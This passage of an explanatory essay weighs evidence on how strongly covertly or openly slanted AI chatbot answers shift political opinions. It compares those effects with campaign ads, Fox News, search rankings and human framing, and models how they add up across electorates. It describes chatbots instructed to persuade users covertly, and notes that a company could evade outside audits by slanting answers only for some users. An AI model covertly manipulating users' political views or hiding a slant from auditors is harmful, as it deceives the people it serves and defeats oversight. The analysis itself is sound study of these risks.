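About 60% of the effect remained after three weeks (0.101 of the original 0.168). Only one of the four surveys between five and eight weeks found a significant effect on its own, so how quickly it fades is uncertain. The effect on some beliefs lasted longer. For example, agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower after eight weeks. Readers may keep an impression of what experts think after their overall attitude has moved back.

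In the *Science* study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o's effect faded at a broadly similar rate, with 36% to 42% of it remaining after a month. That study tested open persuasion on British political issues, so the agreement is encouraging, but two experiments cannot establish a general rate. Velez and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots changed political opinions and ingrained prejudices, "sometimes durably". They had planned to survey participants again four weeks after the UBI experiment but cancelled the survey because the initial effect was so small, so they have no direct measurement of how long either the covert asides or the open conversation affected opinions about UBI.

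The gap between the open and covert treatments shrinks when fading is taken into account. If the open conversation's effect had faded as it did in the *Science* study, about 0.14 of its 0.36 standard deviations would have remained after a month, only about twice the 0.068 estimated for people who met a covert argument at some point during the eight weeks. The headline difference is tenfold partly because opinions were measured within minutes of the open conversation but days or weeks after a covert argument.

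The effects of slanted answers can still add up if people get them often enough. Suppose a person gets a slanted answer on the same issue every three weeks, each answer has the same initial effect, and 60% of any shift in opinion remains when the next answer comes. The total shift right after each answer would grow towards 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the effect of a single answer. In practice, a familiar argument would probably persuade less the fifth time than the first.

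The weekly surveys in the UBI experiment showed no such growth. Their estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear trend. But the average participant had only about two conversations in which the chatbot mentioned UBI, so the experiment barely tested frequent repetition. No experiment here has measured the effect of asking a slanted chatbot about a topic such as immigration every day.

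A shift in opinion also has less time to fade when someone reads a slanted answer shortly before a decision. The share of Claude conversations about elections and voting was about ten times higher on Election Day than in late September. If a voter asked about a ballot measure in the morning and voted that afternoon, a shift that loses 40% of its size in three weeks would still be almost intact.

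## How the effects compare with advertising, news and search results

Whether a shift in opinion is small depends on the standard. In the history experiment by Shu and colleagues, the liberal summaries moved readers' opinions by 0.28 standard deviations. That is small by Cohen's conventional labels but large compared with other influences, at several times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement. The shift can't be judged by its consequences, because nobody checked whether it lasted or changed a vote.

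In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the arrival of Fox News, a conservative cable channel, raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points nationwide. That is a small effect, and much smaller than the 3.5-point swing to the Republicans since 1996 in the towns they studied. But it amounted to about 200,000 votes in an election decided by 537 votes in Florida, and they consider it likely to have been decisive.

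### Campaign advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch current campaign ads or a car insurance ad. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote.

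On average, an ad moved ratings of its target by 0.049 points in the intended direction (95% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.09). The 0.7-percentage-point effect on vote choice was not statistically significant. If ratings varied about as much as opinions did in the universal basic income (UBI) experiment, 0.049 points is a Cohen's d of about 0.035, less than a fifth of the usual threshold for a small effect (0.2). Attack ads and positive ads worked about equally well, as did ads from outside groups and ads from candidates.

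These figures describe one more ad in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. They don't show what a whole campaign achieves.

Later ads had somewhat larger effects. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested 617 of their own ads on more than 500,000 respondents. In races below the presidential level, the average ad moved stated vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, the average effect was 0.8 points. The smaller effect in the presidential race fits the idea that people are easier to persuade about unfamiliar subjects, but the drop in other races between 2018 and 2020 must have another cause.

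The researchers expect much smaller effects outside surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital ads by precinct in a real campaign and found that more than 1.1 million ad impressions had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

The advertising research also shows that single experiments can mislead. In the 2016 series, the weekly estimates for candidate ratings ran from nearly −0.5 to 0.43 points but varied no more than chance would explain. (The upper figure is from *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, which corrects eight errors without changing any conclusion.) If journals had published only the significant results, readers would have seen four large effects, three of them in the wrong direction. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing every experiment in the archive. Chatbot studies are published one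 at a time, so the published effects may be somewhat too large, although preregistration and big samples reduce the risk.

### Fox News and other slanted news

Fox News launched in October 1996 and had to persuade local cable companies one by one to carry it. By November 2000 it was available in about 20% of the towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan studied, and neighbouring towns often differed in whether they had it for reasons unrelated to politics. This created a natural experiment, in which researchers study the effects of a treatment they did not assign. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns with the channel than in towns without it.

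Before Fox News existed, the towns that later got it had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than other towns, which supports a causal interpretation. An earlier draft of the paper found no effect, which is a reason for some caution. Republicans also gained in Senate races, most of which Fox News did not cover directly, so the channel seems to have shifted viewers' general outlook, not just their opinion of one candidate. No experiment described here has tested whether a chatbot with a general slant would do the same.

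Most people in a town with Fox News did not watch it, so DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated the share of its viewers it persuaded to vote Republican. In one version of their analysis, having the channel on cable raised the share of residents who had watched it in the past week by 12.7 percentage points and the Republican vote share by 0.42 points. Dividing 0.42 by 12.7 gives an estimate of 3.3%, or 3.4% after a correction for turnout. A version that compares towns within the same county gives 8.3%.

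This is the source of the claim in the working paper by DellaVigna and Kaplan (2006) that Fox News convinced 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. The published paper specifies that the figure refers to viewers who were not already voting Republican. The figure also depends on who counts as a viewer, and 3% to 8% is based on everyone who remembered watching in the past week. If only people who recorded at least half an hour in a viewing diary count, the estimate rises to between 11% and 28%, because the same number of votes is attributed to far fewer viewers.

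Some of those "convinced" were people who would otherwise not have voted, rather than Democrats who switched. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate the effects on turnout and vote switching separately.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a different source of chance variation, the channel's position in the cable line-up, which affects how much people watch it. They estimate that an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week, or about two hours a year, raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched more because of the channel's position.

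Slanted news does not always move readers in the direction of its slant. DellaVigna and Kaplan describe an experiment in which Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave people free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times* before a 2005 election for governor. The *Post* raised the share who reported voting Democratic from 29.1% to 36.3%. The share was also higher among people who received the *Times*, but that increase was not statistically significant. It may be due to chance, but it resembles the result in which a neutral chatbot made people more favourable to liberal policies. In both cases, the information could have mattered more than the slant.

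### Search rankings

A search engine is more like a chatbot than television is, because people come to it with a question. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, using search results ranked to favour one candidate. They report that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that the bias can be hidden so well that people show no awareness of it. According to The Journalist's Resource, voters who knew little about the candidates were among the more susceptible.

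Epstein (2023) included the paper in *America's Digital Shield*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on competition and consumer rights.

The 20% applies only to undecided voters, so the gap between it and the advertising effects is smaller than it looks. Suppose a tenth of the electorate is undecided and searches online, and these voters are evenly split between two candidates. A relative increase of 20% would raise one candidate's support among them from 50% to 60%. That is a gain of one percentage point across the whole electorate, about the same as the effect of an ad in the 2020 experiments. If the 20% were in percentage points, the gain would be two points.

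A search company might also be unable to achieve this in a real campaign. Voters would see ads and news from both sides, they might not search for the candidates at all, and any shift could fade before election day. The experiments measure the effect biased rankings could have, and are not evidence that any company has used them this way.

### Framing by human writers

The closest benchmark for the effect of a framing prompt is the effect of framing by people. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects when people saw competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour.

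Competition matters for chatbots because a user who reads one slanted summary sees only one frame, while someone following a public debate hears several. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, which is consistent with this.

Framing may work differently on issues that people are already arguing about. *Framing Effects* describes a 2015 study by Bechtel and colleagues, who ran an experiment during a Swiss referendum on immigration. Frames strengthened voters' existing party loyalties, whichever side the frame favoured.

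### The results side by side

The table compares these benchmarks with the main results for prompted models. For the history summaries, positive numbers mean a shift in the liberal direction.

| Influence | Effect | Outcome | Baseline | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign ad, 2016 | 0.049 points on a five-point scale | Rating of a candidate | Car insurance ad | Right after viewing |
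| One campaign ad, 2016 | 0.7 percentage points (not significant) | Stated vote choice | Car insurance ad | Right after viewing |
| One campaign ad, 2018 and 2020 | 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points | Stated vote choice | People not shown the ad | Right after viewing |
| Fox News on local cable | 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points | Republican share of actual votes | Towns without the channel | Up to four years after launch |
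| Watching Fox News | 3% to 8% of non-Republican viewers (11% to 28% with a stricter definition of viewer) | Actual votes | Not watching | Up to four years after launch |
| Biased search rankings | 20% or more | Stated preference of undecided voters | Preference before searching | Right after searching |
| Framing by human writers | "Medium-sized" | Attitudes and emotions | Varies | Varies |
| Liberal, default and conservative history summaries | d = 0.28, 0.14 and −0.13 | Opinions on related issues | Wikipedia | Right after reading |
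| Three-minute chat with a model told to argue | 10.6 percentage points | Support for a policy | Same models without the instruction | Right after the chat |
| Eight weeks of covert asides | 0.034 standard deviations | Opinion of UBI | Ordinary chatbot | End of the eight weeks |
| One openly persuasive chat | 0.36 standard deviations | Opinion of UBI | Chat about autumn | Right after the chat |

### Why the rows are hard to compare

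Some of the outcomes these studies measure are easier to change than others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck asked about favourability and vote choice because they expected people to change their opinion of a candidate before changing their vote. Policy opinions are probably easier to change than votes, so a chatbot could shift opinions on a policy by ten points and change almost no votes.

**The denominators** differ too. The Fox News figure of 3% to 8% is a persuasion rate, which counts only people who were exposed and not already on the persuader's side:

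persuasion rate = change in support / (share newly exposed × share not already in support)

DellaVigna and Kaplan apply this formula to laboratory experiments by Ansolabehere and Iyengar, in which one thirty-second ad raised support for its sponsor by an average of 3.8 percentage points, from 53.0% to 56.8%. Everybody saw the ad and 47% did not already support the sponsor, so the persuasion rate was 3.8 / 47, or about 8%. If support had started at 90%, the same 3.8-point increase would have meant a persuasion rate of 38%.

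By the same formula, a chatbot that raises support for a policy from 50% to 60% has a persuasion rate of 20%, compared with 8% for the laboratory ad. The chatbot's average effect is 10 percentage points, and the ad's is 3.8. Comparing the chatbot's 10 points with the ad's 8% would understate the chatbot's advantage, because the two figures measure different things.

Persuasion rates are also hard to compare when effects are measured after different lengths of time. The rate is 8% both for thirty seconds of advertising, measured within the same session, and for the higher of the two main Fox News estimates, which is based on real votes cast after months or years of viewing. Most of the ad's effect might have disappeared by election day, while the Fox News estimate already includes any fading before the vote, so the equal rates don't show that an ad is as influential as a news channel.

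The last major difference is **attention**. In the 2016 ad experiments, more than nine in ten people assigned to a campaign ad remembered seeing one, but at home many would have left the room or looked at their phones. People paid to read a history summary or chat about gun control are similarly attentive. The town-level Fox News estimate already includes everyone who ignored the channel, so it needs no correction for attention.

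### Which comparisons hold up

A fair comparison would keep the outcome, baseline, exposure and delay the same. No two benchmarks in the table match on all four, but some are close enough for a useful comparison.

Aldahoul and colleagues compare the average effect of all their chats, 3.5 percentage points, with the advertising results and conclude that models are at least as persuasive as professional campaign ads. They acknowledge that the outcomes differ, but a bigger problem is that the average combines steered chats with natural ones, which had no detectable effect. The claim is therefore reasonable for chatbots told to argue for a position, but not for chatbots in general.

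The steered chats can be compared fairly well with ads because both kinds of experiment measured opinions immediately, among people paid to take part. Neither kind shows how much the effects would weaken over time or among people paying less attention. The chats' 10.6-point effect is more than four times the largest average effect for ads. Some of that gap must come from the longer exposure and from asking about policies instead of candidates. To measure the chatbot's own advantage, researchers would have to test ads and chats about the same policy.

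Velez and colleagues compare their chatbot's covert asides to campaign ads, and both effects are measured on a five-point scale. Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved opinion of universal basic income (UBI) by 0.05 points, about as much as one ad moved ratings of a candidate. The comparison puts the chatbot at some disadvantage, because many of its users never saw a mention of UBI, while nearly everyone assigned to an ad watched it.

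The history summaries do not appear to change opinions more than human-written framing does. If "medium-sized" means about 0.5, as it does on Cohen's scale, the summaries' effects of 0.13 to 0.28 are smaller than is usual in framing experiments. But many of those experiments compare two opposing frames, and the comparable figure for the summaries is the gap of about 0.4 between the liberal and conservative versions, which would make GPT-4o's framing roughly as effective as a person's. The summaries' advantage over ads is less certain, since a page about an unfamiliar strike had more room to change opinions than one more ad about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump.

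The Fox News estimates and the 20% figure for search rankings cannot show whether a slanted chatbot influences people more or less than those media do. But the Fox News estimates are the best evidence here that slanted information can change real votes when people keep coming back to it. A chatbot with a general slant might affect regular users similarly, but testing that would require following them through an election.

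## Whether a small effect matters across millions of readers

An instruction that changes the mind of one reader in a hundred could change 100,000 minds among ten million readers. Aldahoul and colleagues warn that models controlled by companies or governments may become a powerful means of political influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, doubts that persuasion by AI will make as much difference as some people claim, because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

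For slanted answers to have a political consequence through sheer numbers, six things have to be true:

1. The effect on readers is real.
2. It carries over from survey answers to settled attitudes or votes.
3. It reaches many people.
4. It lasts until people decide something, or further answers renew it.
5. The pushes run mostly in one direction.
6. The outcome is close enough, or the issue open enough, for the total to matter.

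Most experiments with slanted models test only whether the effect is real, so someone can accept all their results and still reject the conclusion.

### Objections and replies

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, warn that the smaller an effect is, the greater the risk that it comes entirely from a flaw in the study, such as the influence of the experimenter's expectations. The direction of the results is fairly good evidence against this explanation. Liberal and conservative summaries of the same events moved readers in opposite directions, and participants who only wanted to please the researchers would first have had to recognize which kind they were reading. This reasoning doesn't apply to default slant, for which the evidence is much thinner.

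Changing a survey answer commits a reader to nothing, and none of these experiments measured whether readers of a slanted chatbot voted differently. There is some evidence that models can influence behaviour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models got people to give more real money to charity. But giving money during an appeal is easier than changing a vote months later. Changes in survey answers are probably most likely to carry over to votes on ballot measures, where the survey question is almost the same as the one on the ballot.

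*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also points out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it, a step that most experiments skip. Tadepalli adds that if models persuade better than experts, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use them, there should be signs of this in real politics by now, but finds none. This is a strong objection to fears about campaigns, which have to compete for attention. It is a weaker objection to fears about the company that runs a chatbot, because users come to the chatbot with their own questions. The company's influence on an issue is still limited by how many users ask about it.

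Changes in opinion also fade. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 5,198 people watched a video or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition. The chat raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points, or 57%, remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had nearly the same effect (0.349 points), and 56% of it remained. So persuasion by a chatbot seems to fade about as fast as persuasion by a person. Both treatments argued openly for a policy, though, and a framing prompt may have a smaller lasting effect.

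The effects of liberal and conservative prompting could cancel out, but only if they are equally strong and reach equally large audiences. The effects of default slant are less likely to cancel out, since most models lean the same way.

Most elections aren't close, and in one that is, many things could have tipped the result, including rain in a single city. Unlike rain, a company's instruction to a language model might be part of a plan to influence the result. Public opinion can also matter outside elections, because legislators read polls. On new subjects, such as rules for chatbots, many people have no settled view, so their opinions may be easier to change.

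### The arithmetic

A simple formula combines most of these conditions:

total shift = effect × reach × share that lasts × share that carries over − opposing pushes

The inputs in this example are all hypothetical. Suppose a slanted chatbot raises support for a candidate by 10 percentage points among the people it reaches, who make up 5% of an electorate of 10 million. Suppose also that 30% of the effect remains on election day and half of that turns into votes. The total shift would be 10 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.075 percentage points, or 7,500 people.

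The next table keeps the effect at 10 points and the carry-over at 50%, and changes the other inputs.

| Hypothetical case | Reach | Share that lasts | Opposing pushes, in points | Total shift, in points | People in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slanted model, low reach | 5% | 30% | 0 | 0.075 | 7,500 |
| One slanted model, high reach and frequent renewal | 50% | 90% | 0 | 2.25 | 225,000 |
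| Two rival models, equal audiences | 25% each | 90% | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rival models, unequal audiences | 30% and 20% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 45,000 |

High reach and renewal make the total thirty times as large. Ten of those thirty times come from reach and three from renewal.

When two equally popular models lean in opposite directions, the net effect is zero, but each has moved 112,500 people, and the two camps could end up further apart. With equal audiences but effects of 10 and 6 points, the stronger side would gain a net 0.45 points, the same as in the last row. Unequal effects are plausible, since the models Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 all persuaded more people when arguing the liberal side, although the two sides were argued to different audiences.

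Doubling any one of the effect, the reach, the share that lasts or the share that carries over doubles the shift before subtracting opposing pushes. Some of these inputs could plausibly vary more widely than others. The table below starts from the low-reach case and varies one input at a time between two hypothetical values.

| Input | Low and high value | Total shift, in points | People in 10 million |
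|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 4 and 20 points | 0.03 to 0.15 | 3,000 to 15,000 |
| Reach | 1% and 50% | 0.015 to 0.75 | 1,500 to 75,000 |
| Share that lasts | 10% and 90% | 0.025 to 0.225 | 2,500 to 22,500 |
| Share that carries over | 10% and 100% | 0.015 to 0.15 | 1,500 to 15,000 |
| Opposing pushes | None and equal | 0.075 to 0 | 7,500 to 0 |

Reach changes the answer most. Few users ask about any one issue in an ordinary month, but a general slant or an AI summary on a search page could reach a large part of an electorate. Pushes in opposite directions are the only input that can cancel or reverse the total effect. The range for the size of the effect is the input most likely to go out of date. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, finds it surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive AI systems are now, or were even three months earlier.

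The formula treats its inputs as independent, but in practice they are related. The people who talk politics with a chatbot may have the firmest opinions, in which case high reach goes with a small effect. Low reach goes with a large effect when voters ask about an obscure ballot measure on election day, because they have few prior opinions and will vote within hours. If 5% of voters do this and the whole 10-point effect lasts and carries over, the total is 0.5 points, or 50,000 people. That is almost seven times the low-reach figure for the same effect and reach.

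### From a shift in votes to a changed result

If the 7,500 people would otherwise have voted for the opponent, a shift of 0.075 points changes the gap between two candidates by 0.15 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If the margins in a set of contests were spread evenly from a 10-point win for one side to a 10-point win for the other, the shift would change the result only where the favoured side would have lost by less than 0.15 points, which is 0.15 / 20, or 0.75%, of the contests. The high-reach shift of 2.25 points would change the gap by 4.5 points and the result in 22.5% of the contests.

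A small push will therefore almost never change a result, but its chance of doing so is proportional to its size, so even a very small push could change one. A slanted chatbot could also push every contest in the same direction on the same day. Across 100 such contests, the low-reach slant would change fewer than one result on average, and the high-reach slant about 22.

Measuring such a push directly would be nearly impossible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.075 percentage points in an evenly divided vote, researchers would need about seven million people in each of two groups, more than the whole hypothetical electorate. Tadepalli's failure to find AI persuasion in real politics is good evidence against large effects, but an effect this small would leave no visible signs. Nobody can confirm the total from election results either, so the case for or against it has to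 rest on estimates of each input.

### When small effects add up and when they fade

Psychologists have debated this question more generally. Funder and Ozer reject Cohen's labels of small, medium and large as meaningless without a frame of reference. They consider a correlation of .05 (a d of about 0.1) very small for explaining a single event but think it can have consequences before long. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (*Small Effects*, 2022) add that complex psychological phenomena probably have many causes, so any one cause is likely to have only a small effect.

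Funder and Ozer give the example of a political consultant choosing between two television advertisements whose persuasiveness differs by a correlation of .05. Thirty million people will see the chosen one, and Funder and Ozer call the choice obviously consequential. That correlation is equivalent to a d of about 0.1. On an evenly divided question, this is a difference of about four percentage points, or 1.2 million viewers, right after viewing. If 30% of the difference lasts and half of that turns into votes, as in the hypothetical election, it comes to 180,000 votes.

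The number of people affected is large partly because the audience is large. A 0.6% shift is the same proportion of thirty thousand people as of thirty million, and a bigger electorate usually takes more votes to swing. The size of the audience matters if the readers make up a large share of the people who decide and are all pushed the same way.

Repetition can also make a small effect matter. Funder and Ozer recount a calculation by the psychologist Robert Abelson, who found that a professional baseball player's skill has a correlation of only .056 with success in a single at-bat. Over a season of about 550 at-bats, luck largely averages out, and the correlation between skill and batting average rises to about .8. Skill's influence on each at-bat stays the same, but every hit counts towards the season's average.

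The effects of slanted answers would add up if each answer changed the reader's opinion separately and permanently. Funder and Ozer acknowledge that repeated effects can also level off, stop or reverse. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues ask researchers to name both the processes that would enlarge an effect outside the laboratory and those that would shrink it. By February 2022, 31 of the 48 articles that cited Götz and colleagues did so to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered a counterargument. The table shows how some of these processes apply to chatbots.

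| Process | Change in the effect | What it could look like with a slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Larger | A user asks about immigration every week and keeps getting the same emphasis |
| Cascade | Larger | A reader passes the account on to friends who never saw it |
| Habituation | Smaller | The fifth answer with the same emphasis adds almost nothing |
| Counter-response | Smaller | Users become suspicious, or opponents publicise the slant |
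| Return to a set point | Smaller | Party loyalty draws people back to their old view |

As an example of a cascade, Anvari and colleagues cite an experiment on 61 million American Facebook users, in which political messages affected the votes of both the recipients and their close friends. No experiment described here has measured whether readers of slanted AI answers pass them on. The eight-week field experiment on universal basic income found no build-up of the effect over time, but it barely tested repeated exposure. The evidence that effects fade is better, because several experiments have measured fading directly.

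A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, borrow the example of a bulletproof vest. It greatly improves the survival of people who get shot, but has a tiny effect on average survival among everyone who wears one, because hardly anyone gets shot. They point out that psychology experiments seldom resemble this, since the treatment could work on nearly all the participants. In the history experiment, likewise, every participant read a summary, so the small average is the effect on readers, undiluted by people who read nothing. The covert asides about basic income didn't reach everyone, which partly explains their small average effect, but they had little effect even on the people they reached.

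Primbs and colleagues also insist that anyone who claims a small effect will accumulate should provide evidence, or at least an argument that could be proven wrong. The arithmetic above is such an argument, because showing that reach never gets near 50% or that a fifth answer has no effect would refute its high-reach case.

Scaling a single small study up to the size of a country usually produces a large but unreliable number, because the error grows along with the estimate. In the field experiment, covert asides moved support for a monthly payment by one percentage point, which would be 100,000 people in an electorate of ten million. But the 95% interval runs from 160,000 people in the wrong direction to 370,000 in the intended one. Funder and Ozer note that it takes about 1,500 participants just to distinguish a correlation of .05 from zero.

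### One provider and many sources

A campaign that wants to persuade people with a chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it. Including the cost of recruiting them, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that each persuaded voter would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, which are much easier to scale up. At those prices, persuading 7,500 voters would cost between $360,000 and $555,000, and persuading 225,000 would cost roughly $11 million to $17 million. The operator of a popular chatbot already has an audience, and for almost no money it can add a sentence to the system prompt that can affect every user's next conversation.

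Concentration also removes a protection that comes from having many separate sources. If 100 newspapers of equal size each lean 10 units left or right depending on a coin toss, their slants mostly offset one another, and the average lean across all readers is typically about one unit. With four newspapers the typical figure is five units, and with one it is ten. The average lean grows because there are fewer independent decisions, even though each newspaper is as biased as before.

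Competition between chatbots protects readers less when the chatbots share a political slant. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested had similar effects on opinion, and the researchers cite earlier work in which political biases were highly correlated across models. Someone who leaves one chatbot because of its default slant may well find the same slant in the next. But if a single company covertly instructs its model to favor one side, it can influence only its own customers, and outsiders can compare its answers with those of its competitors. A government that required the same slant from every provider would remove both limits.

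Users could also leave a slanted chatbot. Velez and colleagues generated replies to the opening messages of conversations from their field experiment, using both the covert instruction and an openly persuasive one. A reward model, a program that predicts which replies users will prefer, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. If real users share these preferences, open persuasion will drive away more of them than covert persuasion. Influence alone may not drive them away. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, users rated some models as clearly more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, although the models had similar influence. People who pick a chatbot for its pleasant answers will therefore learn little about its influence from that choice.

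Outside audits depend less on what users notice. Comparing a chatbot's answers over time works well for detecting a sudden new instruction, provided the auditor receives the same answers as ordinary users. A company could evade this by slanting answers only for people in one state or for accounts with a history of political questions. Audits may also come too late for a particular vote, and users still have to hear about the results and care about them.

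These checks make a strong, sudden slant a risky way for one company to influence an election. They protect much less against a mild slant that most models share and have had from the start, though the evidence that slant affects opinion is weakest for that kind.

### Objections that don't depend on the size of the effect

Hewitt and colleagues list three concerns about chatbots' influence: it could tilt political support undemocratically, have no connection with the truth, or undermine people's ability to form their own views. Only the first requires a shift in average opinion.

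Consent is the clearest case, because someone can object to covert influence on behalf of a single reader, even one whose vote never changes. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that process. A covert framing prompt falls somewhere between them. A reader can check every fact in the slanted Seattle summary but cannot inspect the rule used to select those facts. One test is whether the influence would persist if readers knew about it. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instruction to persuade them, its effect fell by about half, so a good part of the persuasion had depended on people not knowing about the instruction.

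All teaching involves selection, and nobody expects a history teacher to get consent before emphasizing wages over electricity. This is a convincing defense of the choices a writer makes in trying to explain a subject, but it is less convincing when an operator makes the choice for a political purpose and hides it.

Another concern is that a whole population might come to know the same few things. If one model explained the Seattle strike to everyone, millions of people might know about the strikers' food halls and almost nobody about the dispute over the electric utility. Opinions about strikes could stay as varied as before even if people based them on a narrower range of facts. The available evidence covers only opinions, and it doesn't suggest that they become more alike. After the policy chats in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, participants' answers on general political issues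 were slightly more spread out than before, by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference from people who had chatted about travel was not quite significant (p = .07). To test whether the range of facts narrows, researchers would need to ask many users of the same model what they know about a subject and compare them with people who used a variety of sources.

Of the harms AI persuasion could cause, lost trust may require the least actual influence. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that people may stop believing elections are fair if they think politicians use AI to meddle in them, even when this barely happens. Such suspicion is hard to dispel because a losing candidate could blame a slanted chatbot for 7,500 votes, and no study of the results could disprove the claim. Alarm about AI persuasion could therefore reduce trust even if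 the persuasion itself has little effect. Published system prompts and regular audits would help even if they never uncovered a slant, because the winner could cite them as evidence against such a claim.

### Whether a newspaper is any different

Newspaper owners have always had political opinions. They choose which strike to put on the front page and whether to lead with the hungry families or the stopped streetcars, and democracies protect their right to do so. Chen, Kalla and Le call persuasion a legitimate and central feature of democratic debate, and they locate the risks of AI persuasion in foreign interference, the manipulation of vulnerable people and large-scale misinformation. On this view, an accurate summary with a conservative emphasis is ordinary political speech, even when a model writes it.

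The comparison holds for the text itself. Human writers frame events about as effectively as GPT-4o did, and an openly slanted cable channel has changed how people voted. Anyone who finds a slanted summary intolerable in itself would have to say the same of most opinion journalism.

Newspapers and chatbots reach their readers differently. Every buyer of a newspaper gets much the same pages, so a critic or rival editor can read them and respond publicly. A chatbot answers in private and can vary its answers from one user to the next. Regular readers of a newspaper also usually know its politics, and many chose it for that reason. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a strike in 1919 has not chosen a political point of view, and may read the answer as they would an encyclopedia entry.

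None of these differences is permanent. A company could offer a chatbot with a declared conservative outlook, publish its framing prompt and compete with liberal and centrist rivals. Its influence would then be hard to distinguish from a newspaper's, even if it changed more votes than a covert slant would. Conversely, a newspaper that printed a different front page for each subscriber and denied having an editorial line would deserve the same objections as a chatbot with a covert slant.
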